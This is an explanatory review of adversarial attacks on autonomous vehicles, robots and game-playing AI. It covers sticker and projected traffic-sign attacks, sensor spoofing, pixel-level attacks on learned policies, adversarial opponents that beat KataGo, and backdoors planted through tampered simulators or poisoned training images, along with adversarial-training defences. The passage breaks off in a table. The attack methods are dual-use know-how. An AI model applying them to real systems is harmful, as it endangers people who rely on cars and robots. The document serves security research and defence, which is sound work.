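Attackers can change what a camera records without touching it. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a vehicle's camera system accepted projected traffic signs as real. *AD²* (2026) simulates two less obvious attacks. In one, sound disturbs the motion sensors of an image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. In the other, electromagnetic interference adds coloured strips to the picture.

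The camera records a printed pattern correctly, but the object detector, the network that finds and labels objects, then misreads the image. Such patterns are physical adversarial examples. Altered medical images are digital ones, and written signs that vision-language models follow as instructions are a form of prompt injection. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), a car could brake if its detector reads a high speed limit as a low one, speed up if it makes the reverse error, or drive through a junction if it reads a stop sign as a speed limit. The stop-sign error was the hardest to cause.

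Many experiments on printed patterns bear little resemblance to real driving. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed signs on A4 paper and photographed some from half a metre away. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that even attacks that make a detector miss an object more than 70% of the time may have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

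### Traffic signs on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently mislead a commercial car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

The team borrowed or rented four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US and reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to stop software from recognising a sign. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. One car could read both, one only the stop sign and two only the speed limit, which made 30 combinations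 of attack, detector, sign and car. The team tested each combination three times, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for detectors the attacks weren't designed on. The reported rates also did not predict which attacks would do best. An attack with a reported rate of 89.8% never worked on any car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% fooled a car three times out of three.

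An attack that fails in all three runs of a combination could still have a success rate as high as 63%, with 95% confidence. The 84 failures across all 28 combinations are better evidence that these attacks rarely work on the tested cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

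The researchers attribute part of the gap to the cars' memory for signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still registered the sign after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. These cars clear a sign from memory only after they have passed it.

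A sign is harder to hide from a car that remembers the signs it has detected, because the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are m such moments during the approach, and the attack works at each one with probability f, independently of the others. Hiding the sign then succeeds with probability f^m. Making the car register a sign that does not exist takes only one success, so its probability is 1 − (1 − f)^m. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and creating a false one 97%. The usual method of averaging over video frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to the three hiding attacks, for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. The success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 48% to 5% and from 87% to 45%.

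Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack on the stop sign, and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it. The low test speed may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is. If a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, it gets about 22 opportunities to do so at 5 mph but only 4 or 5 at 25 mph. An attack that has a 90% chance of working each time would hide the sign on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph.

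The formula also predicts that attacks that create false signs should work much better than attacks that hide real ones, and a later study supports this. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that software recognises as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past the patterns ten times in each scenario. On 97% of the passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the pattern for a real sign.

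Both studies checked what the car displayed, not whether it braked. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while earlier patterns never did because the software recognised them too late. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a physical test vehicle that its operators had told to drive straight ahead. In every run, patterns on a phone screen switched its steering between left, straight and right as the researchers intended. This shows that an image can control steering on a research platform, but not that it can do so on a car that people can buy.

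### Fooling several sensors at once

Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, protects a car against only some attacks, and which ones depends on the rule for combining them. If the car brakes whenever its camera or its lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by creating a fake obstacle in either sensor's data. If it brakes only when both detect one, an attacker can keep it from braking by hiding a real obstacle from either sensor. With a majority vote among three sensors, the attacker has to fool two.

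Some attacks give one sensor false data that is consistent with another sensor's data. A single camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) placed false lidar points behind a real car, within the cone of space that the car covers in the camera image. The image still shows a car in that direction, so it does not contradict the false points, and the fusion software may put the car at the wrong distance or miss it. The team controlled the distance of the false points with real hardware, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both vehicles moving.

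Adding more sensors of the same kind offers limited protection. Lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so Sato and colleagues expect that only one usually covers any given spot. They also cite earlier work on objects that neither a camera nor a lidar detects. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the problems researchers have overlooked.

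### What each defence misses

Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, are useful for cross-checks because lasers and false satellite signals don't affect them, although sound can disturb some. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, detected lidar spoofing by comparing the lidar's position estimate with one from inertial sensors, and reduced the resulting error. But inertial estimates drift, because small measurement errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² adds up to half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, so the comparison catches a sudden jump in position more easily than a gradual shift.

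The British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, a ground-based radio system, as another source of position for ships, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). An attacker would then have to fake consistent signals from two unrelated radio systems.

Authentication counters spoofing by having the satellite add a digital signature to its message or ranging code, so the receiver can reject signals without a valid one. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast signed messages, but civil GPS signals typically still have no authentication, as Raymaker and colleagues note. A signature stops an attacker from inventing messages, but not from recording genuine ones and rebroadcasting them late, which changes the arrival times and therefore the calculated position. Spoofing can also go unnoticed between checks. The schemes that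 Shepard and colleagues discussed in 2012 would have authenticated each signal only once every five minutes, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in that time. Authentication also can't restore a jammed signal.

Software can also check whether successive readings are physically possible. Raymaker and colleagues' limits detect ships whose reported positions jump implausibly far, but an attacker who shifts the position slowly can stay within them. If a ship is sailing at 15 knots and the attacker shifts its reported position sideways at 2 knots, the reported speed rises only to 15.1 knots, but the position is off by 3.7 kilometres after an hour. Tighter limits would catch this sooner but would also raise more false alarms from currents and ordinary errors.

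Anomaly detectors check for signs of the attack itself. Measuring radio power at the receiver can expose a crude spoofer but usually misses one whose signal is only slightly stronger than the satellites' signals. Checking the shape of the received signal can reveal a second transmitter, but Shepard and colleagues warn that reflections from buildings look similar, especially to a moving receiver. Lidar jamming should be easier to recognise because it leaves a distinctive scatter of random points, but detecting it does not restore a pedestrian missing from the lidar data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes a neural network that recovers the real points from a fuller record of the returning light.

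A detector that checks every camera frame must also raise very few false alarms. At 20 frames a second, one false alarm in 10,000 frames means an alarm about every eight minutes. If the car stops each time, it endangers the traffic behind it, and an attacker can block a road by triggering the alarm. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down as a simple first response, but they consider the right recovery an open problem that depends heavily on the situation.

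## How can an opponent exploit a policy learned by trial and error?

A policy can choose a dangerous action even when every sensor works. An attacker can cause this by making tiny changes to what the policy observes, or by acting in the same environment in ways that lead the policy to make a mistake even though its observations are accurate. An attacker with access to training can also plant a reaction in the policy and trigger it later.

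### Small changes to the image

Researchers first tried tiny changes on policies that play Atari video games. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies for four games with three learning algorithms, then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the method works out whether making it lighter or darker would do more to push the policy away from its normal action, and shifts it that way by a small amount ε. The change to the image x is

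η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is an error measure that grows as the policy moves away from the action it would normally choose. With ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by half or more in many cases.

Such small changes matter because they add up across many inputs. The policies took in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If a policy simply multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results, shifting every number by 0.001 in the worst direction would move the total by about 28 times the average size of a weight. Turning one typical pixel from black to white would move it by only about the size of one weight. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

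An attacker would struggle to deliver this change of 0.001 through a camera, because ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, and rounding to the nearest level would erase it. The attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer. Changing a few pixels by a large amount also worked. In Pong, this added a fake ball below the real one.

The attacker didn't always need a copy of the policy. Huang and colleagues also calculated input changes using one policy and applied them to another that had learned the same game separately. This worked less well, but in most games it still lowered the score significantly, even when the two policies came from different learning algorithms.

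### Waiting for the right moment

The formal model of observation attacks described earlier lets the attacker alter every observation, but many of a policy's decisions hardly matter. In Pong, it makes little difference which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an attack that waits for the decisions that do matter. It measures how strongly the policy prefers its most likely action to its least likely one:

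c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s),

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is only 0.03, and any of them will probably do. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, c is 0.96, and the wrong action may lose the point. The attack alters the image only when c is above a threshold. In five Atari games, it cost the policies as much reward as an attack on every frame, but struck only a quarter as often. A detector that checks each frame would therefore have fewer chances to notice it.

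Lin and colleagues also steered policies into states of their choosing. A network predicted future frames, a planner used the predictions to find actions that led to the chosen state, and the attack altered the policy's input images to make it take those actions. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Moving machines are also more vulnerable at some moments than at others. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes humanoid robots as vulnerable in only a few states and aims its attack at those. According to *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), good opportunities to attack a driving policy are rare and depend on the situation. A drone's wrong turn may be harmless over an open field but causes a crash beside a building.

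### The opponent that lay down

An adversarial policy controls another participant in the victim's environment. It follows the same rules as everyone else but behaves in ways that the victim misjudges. It can change what the victim observes only through its own actions, just as a pedestrian can step off the kerb but can't edit the pixels in a car's camera.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this on simulated robots that play physical games in pairs. Other researchers had already trained the victims for at least 680 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze a victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it. A frozen victim is simply part of the opponent's environment. If T gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state s and both players' actions, the attacker faces

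T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s),

where α stands for the adversary and v for the victim. As with attacks on observations, the attacker can therefore learn by trial and error, and only has to observe the victim's actions, without seeing inside the network. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

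In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a false, fixed reading of the blocker's position, so the runner could not see what the blocker was doing.

| Share of games the blocker won | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
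|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversarial blocker** | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversarial one, so the adversarial blocker must have been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Strange behaviour alone did not explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

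The attack worked better in some settings than in others. In a sumo game, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents. The adversary also won much less often when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers they observe, which is 24 for the humanoid and 15 for the four-legged body. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so this comparison can't confirm their explanation.

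### How a beginner-level program beat KataGo

A more skilled policy might be harder to exploit than the humanoids, which were not especially good at their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human professional. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses this network to search through possible continuations before each move.

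Researchers kept the Go program KataGo fixed and trained an adversary on games against it. The adversary started with random network weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attack required running a copy of KataGo but not reading its weights. The untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played early, weak versions. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched further ahead.

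The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the rule, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting.

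The adversary won by exploiting one kind of position. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary starts a small group that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which wins the game.

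In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and spent more than 100 moves closing in on the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a move that a person with a few months' practice might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

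The researchers don't fully know why KataGo misreads these rings. Its creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs struggle to judge whether a ring-shaped group is safe, and that rings rarely occur in normal play. Wang and colleagues found support for this by changing the colour of one stone in a real position. The change broke the ring, barely affected the score and left the best move the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

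The adversary itself is a poor Go player, ranked at about novice level on a public server. *Human games*, the team's online record of its matches, includes two games in which a novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

### People can copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, then the strongest program available on the server where they played. In the remaining game, he captured the ring but lost on points. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose.

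The attack also worked on other programs, but much better when a human played it. The adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's replies, so it mispredicted the other programs' moves. Pelrine could adapt as he played, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at one search setting. According to Wang and colleagues, other people have since used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs.

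For security, the fact that people can copy the attack may matter more than its 97.3% win rate. Finding the weakness took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, but a Go expert can exploit it after reading the game records. An attacker could similarly study an open-source controller and try the attacks that work against it on a closed one. Fixing the weakness has proved difficult, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new ring attacks still beat versions of KataGo that had trained against earlier ring attacks.

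### Average skill and worst-case skill

KataGo's average skill is its expected win rate against the opponents it normally meets, which was close to 100% against humans. Its worst-case skill is its win rate against the possible opponent that does best against it. This was at most 2.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, because the adversary won 97.3% of those games. A successful attack only sets an upper limit on worst-case skill, because a better attacker might exist, and a failed attack leaves it unknown.

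Training against itself improved KataGo's average skill but did not remove this weakness. Self-play quickly exposes mistakes that the program's own style of play can exploit. But KataGo rarely built rings, so few positions in its training games contained them, and misjudging those positions barely affected its results. Even if one opponent in a million knew the attack, KataGo's average win rate would fall by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

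Greater skill helps somewhat. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary's win rate fell to 72%. That figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. The team also let KataGo search a billion positions at each of five points in games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

### Backdoors planted through a simulator

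A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants deliberately, unlike KataGo's, which arose by accident. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by tampering with the simulator in which an agent learns. Robot developers often use simulators that other people write or run, but calculate the rewards in their own code. The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker can't see or change the rewards, although earlier backdoor attacks relied on this access.

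The tampered simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random actions for a while. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 1 per step and random actions yield 0.2. Five steps of random actions reduce its total reward by 4, while the chosen action doesn't reduce it at all, so the agent learns to take the chosen action whenever it sees the trigger.

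Rathbun and colleagues proved that this works for any task in which random actions are never part of the best policy. Any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the chosen action every time the trigger appears, and is optimal in the real task when the trigger is absent. A buyer could test such a policy any number of times without the trigger and find nothing wrong. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, but the experiments came close. With the trigger in 1% of time steps, policies for three simulated robots took the chosen action, within a small tolerance, 92.4% to 98.5% of the time. Without the trigger, one scored about 6% below a clean policy and the other two scored slightly above.

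In those tests, the trigger was an artificial marker in the agent's input, which nobody could show to a real robot. The team therefore trained two more policies that use a depth camera and transferred them from simulation to real robots. When the trigger was in view, a small wheeled robot that normally avoids other traffic at a crossing accelerated into another robot. A larger robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The runs on real robots were demonstrations, and all the success rates come from simulation.

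Policies that learn by copying recorded examples can have backdoors too. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), researchers added a small red patch to 2.31% of the training images, all from moments when the recorded driver was accelerating, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The resulting policy accelerated almost every time the patch appeared, and otherwise performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the unaltered data.

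### Hostile traffic and misleading objects

Some researchers now test driving policies in simulated traffic designed to make them crash. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that hostile vehicles caused collisions for cars controlled by UniAD and VAD, two neural networks that plan a car's path from sensor data. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), two hand-designed driving policies each failed in 51% of hostile scenarios, while a partly learned one failed in 26%. Learning did not make the car easier to attack in that comparison, although the partly learned policy was still prone to failure at high speed.

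A crash in such a test doesn't always mean the policy is flawed. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser partly because, in cooperative activities such as driving, an attacker may be able to exploit even the best possible policy. A car that always stops for pedestrians is behaving correctly, but anyone can block it by standing in the road. A crash is evidence of a flaw only if a better policy could have avoided it.

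Bystanders, teammates and objects can mislead a learned policy, not only its direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained bystanders to mislead policies in a highway simulator and the video game StarCraft II. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), a single hostile member misled a swarm of real robots. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes patterned cubes and cylinders, designed in simulation, that were only slightly less effective at misleading a camera-based policy on a real robot.

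### Do results from games apply to real machines?

There are good reasons to doubt that these attacks would carry over to real machines. Go has fixed, public rules, and losing does no harm, so an attacker can practise as much as needed. Against a real car that made ten decisions a second, the 20 million steps that Gleave's adversaries needed would take 23 days of non-stop driving, and the car would crash each time the attack succeeded. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. None of the experiments in this section attacked a machine in commercial service.

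An attacker with a good simulator can practise an attack there and then use it on the real machine. Makers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after validating it so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults, which also means the attacker's target stays the same.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attack learned in simulation would work on a real four-legged robot. The robot's controller came from a team that had won an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and it rarely failed in normal use. The attack slightly altered the robot's speed commands and its estimate of its own tilt. When the tilt error could reach 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on a flat floor, and the researchers stopped the test before it hit the ground. At 2 degrees it stayed up, as the simulation had predicted.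 Ordinary errors in the tilt estimate reached almost 3 degrees even when the robot walked indoors undisturbed, so the attack worked mainly through the timing of the errors and their combination with false speed commands.

The researchers fed these errors directly into the robot's software. Someone with that much access could probably do damage in simpler ways, so the experiment is better evidence of hidden weaknesses than of a likely attack. Standard tests can miss such weaknesses. On a simpler controller in simulation, four standard push tests never knocked the robot over in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker limited to the same maximum force succeeded every time.

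Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simpler controller with joysticks for five minutes each. Only three made the robot fall, and their successful attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker, slowed down to make the comparison fairer, needed 1.4 seconds. A casual attacker may therefore never find a weakness like this without help, but the Go experts also had help finding theirs.

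## Can training make a learned policy resistant?

Developers can attack a policy while it is still learning, so that it meets hostile conditions before an opponent creates them. Researchers call this adversarial training. It replaces the usual goal, the best average reward, with the best reward under the worst allowed attack:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over ν in N of J(π, ν) ].

Here ν is an attacker, N is the set of attackers the threat model allows, and J(π, ν) is the expected total reward when policy π faces attacker ν. The minimax rule selects the policy with the highest expected total reward against its worst attacker in N. For example, if one policy scores 100 undisturbed and 10 under its worst attack, and another scores 85 undisturbed and 60 under its worst attack, the minimax rule selects the second policy, whereas ordinary training would select the first.

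Following the rule exactly takes a lot of computation, because the worst attacker changes whenever the policy changes, and finding it even once means training an attacker. Practical methods therefore approximate the rule, but the simplest approximation can produce a very poor policy. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the state-adversarial decision process, trained a simulated one-legged robot while an existing attack altered its observations. When nobody attacked it, the robot scored 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 after training with the attack running in half of the steps, and 6 with the attack running in all of them. The scores probably fell because the robot kept falling over during training and got little practice at hopping.

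### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues' own method leaves the training environment alone and adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σ over visited states s of [ max over s′ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | s′)) ].

D measures how much the action probabilities differ between the true state s and the false state s′, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The training program collects experience as usual, then searches B(s) for each visited state s to find the false observation that would change the action probabilities most. It adjusts the network to shrink that change while still training it to increase reward. Because the exact worst observation is hard to find, the program can instead calculate an upper limit on how much the network's output could change within B(s).

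The drone whose altimeter an attacker can shift by 5 metres shows what this achieves. Suppose the drone should hold a height of 30 metres, and its policy commands a climb of k · (30 − reading) metres per second. The attacker can change the command by 5 metres per second if k = 1, but by only 2.5 if k = 0.5. The smaller k also makes the drone take twice as long to recover from a real gust. If the attacker keeps the reading 5 metres too high, the drone sinks to 25 metres in both cases, and the smaller k only slows the descent.

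The penalty helped a great deal in some tests. In Pong, the agent trained with it won 21–0 under the tiny pixel changes that made an ordinary agent lose every game. A simulated humanoid's score under the strongest of five attacks rose from 884 to 6,074, and its normal score rose from 5,271 to 6,624.

The mathematical argument for the penalty is that the lost reward is at most α · D. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a mistake in α, which should be 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible reward. The correction makes an already loose limit slightly looser, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

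### Training against a learned attacker

Making a network's responses smoother does not help if the plan is a bad one when observations are unreliable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* demonstrates this on a small grid, without a neural network. The agent had learned a perfect route to a target among traps, but an attacker who could shift its apparent position by one square repeatedly made it walk into a trap. A policy that took past observations and actions into account avoided almost all the harm. Memory helps because a series of false positions contradicts the moves the agent has just made, even though a single one may look plausible.

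Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) uses a second network as the attacker. The agent first trains against a fixed attacker. Then the agent is held fixed while the attacker trains against it, losing a point for every point the agent earns. The two steps then repeat. Training the attacker requires running the agent, but not access to its internals.

The table gives each simulated robot's normal score, followed by its lowest score under six kinds of attack. A negative score means the attack made the robot move backwards.

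| Robot | Ordinary training | Penalty only | Learned attacker, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-legged hopper** | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| **Two-legged walker** | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| **Four-legged robot** | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| **Two-legged runner** | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Combining all three measures gave the best result under attack for every robot, but the attacks still lowered scores by 16% to 46% from their normal level. The penalty alone roughly halved the runner's normal score, a large loss if attacks are rare. Training with the learned attacker alone left the four-legged robot with a score of only 33 under attack. Adding memory raised that to 716, and adding the penalty as well raised it to 3,765.

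Training an attacker also takes extra practice runs, and one way to reduce them is to simplify the attacker's task. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a more efficient variant of ATLA in which the attacker picks a target action for the agent rather than a false value for every sensor.

### An opponent that pushes

Policies can also be trained against attacks other than false observations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained them against an opponent that applies forces to the robot, such as a shove to the foot. The robot and the opponent both see the true state, and they take turns learning, as in ATLA. The researchers mainly wanted policies that would still work outside the simulator. They reasoned that unexpected friction or weight acts on a robot like an extra force, so a policy that copes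 with the opponent should cope with these too.

The opponents learned sensible tactics. In one task, a cart balances a pole by moving left and right. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the opponent pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under it. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

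Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with an opponent and 50 without. Even when tested without disturbances, the best two-legged walker scored 5,854 after training with an opponent and 5,418 after training without one. The one-legged hopper scored about the same either way. The policies trained with an opponent also coped better with changes in mass and friction, and with a new opponent trained to beat them.

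The designer must choose where the opponent can push and how hard. If the forces are too weak, the policy learns nothing from them, and if they are too strong, it never succeeds at the task and training becomes unstable. The opponent may also learn faster than the policy, which *Taming the Adversary* (2026) gives as a cause of overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

Training against a single opponent also gives a policy only narrow resistance. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), policies trained against one opponent held up fairly well against random noise, but policies trained against a group did better against a newly trained attacker. Training against a group worked only when just the most damaging opponents kept learning. When all of them did, the finished policy performed badly even against the worst opponent from its own training.

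### What stronger tests found

Policies that once looked robust have done badly in later tests. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports results under six attacks for policies trained with the penalty method and with WocaR, a later method that also estimates how well each action would turn out under attack. Across three simulated robots, the strongest attack reduced the policies' scores by between 52% and 80% from their normal level.

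Results also depend on how the attacker learns. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tested robustly trained policies against attackers trained with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. A two-legged walker that normally scored 4,323 still scored 4,101 against an attacker trained with PPO, but only 293 against the same kind of attacker trained with SAC. The PPO attacker did more damage to a one-legged hopper, which scored 1,528 against PPO and 3,686 against SAC.

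Some recent work makes the existing methods easier to use. The weight κ largely determines how much normal performance a policy gives up for robustness. Developers usually find it by trial and error, then keep it fixed. Andam and colleagues instead set a target for the score under attack, and κ rises while the policy misses that target and falls once it meets it.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 14 robust and six ordinary training methods in 220 settings that disturbed the agent's observations, actions, timing or surroundings. Results were put on a common scale, with 0 and 100 set to fixed reference scores for each task. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, where both groups scored worse.

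ATLA with the penalty was the strongest method among those that learn by interacting with their environment. Although designed to resist false observations, it also did best when the disturbance altered the robot's actions. When several disturbances occurred together, its score and that of the best method that learns from recorded data both fell below half of normal. These figures are averages over many disturbances, some random, so they are a better measure of general robustness than of the worst an attacker could do.

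Chen and colleagues also found that a policy can perform a task well and still behave dangerously. They compared two policies that opened a drawer with a robot arm about equally well. The policy trained to avoid actions whose safety was uncertain stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of attempts, while the one trained only on randomly varied physics never did.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

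Robots make it hard to tell whether the training failed or the task was impossible, since a policy can't always act well on false observations. Go avoids this problem. The opponent can make only legal moves, both players see the whole board, and a program doesn't have to give up ordinary skill to become robust. After an amateurish program beat KataGo by surrounding its ring-shaped groups, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

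KataGo's developer had already begun the first repair in December 2022, by starting some of the program's games against itself from positions based on the ring attack (0.08% of games at first, later a few tenths of a percent). The original attacker never beat the repaired program. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the repaired program, its win rate rose back to 92%. This extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence. The attacker was still capturing rings, with only a slight change of method.

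They also found a new weakness. Starting from an early attacker that had not yet discovered rings, they trained one that tricks KataGo into giving away two stones. KataGo needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider it superhuman. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, another attacker was beating the updated program with larger rings.

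For the second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, which played in 18% of the training games. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers.

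The final version still lost to new attackers. One that had never played any of the intermediate versions won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It started from the early attacker that didn't use rings, but it too learned to capture rings. The repair also appears to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original program beat the repaired one in 66% of games when both searched equally far.

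The third repair tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and might therefore misjudge a large ring. A newly trained program instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played at the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring attacker beat it 78% of the time. The original attacker, which amateurs can beat and which had not been trained against the new program, still won 2.5% of its games at 512 positions per move.

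The next table shows the attackers' win rates where the study gives them, by the number of positions the defending program searched per move. The last column compares the computing power used to train the two sides.

| Repaired program | Attacker | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 | Attacker's computing power as a share of the defender's |
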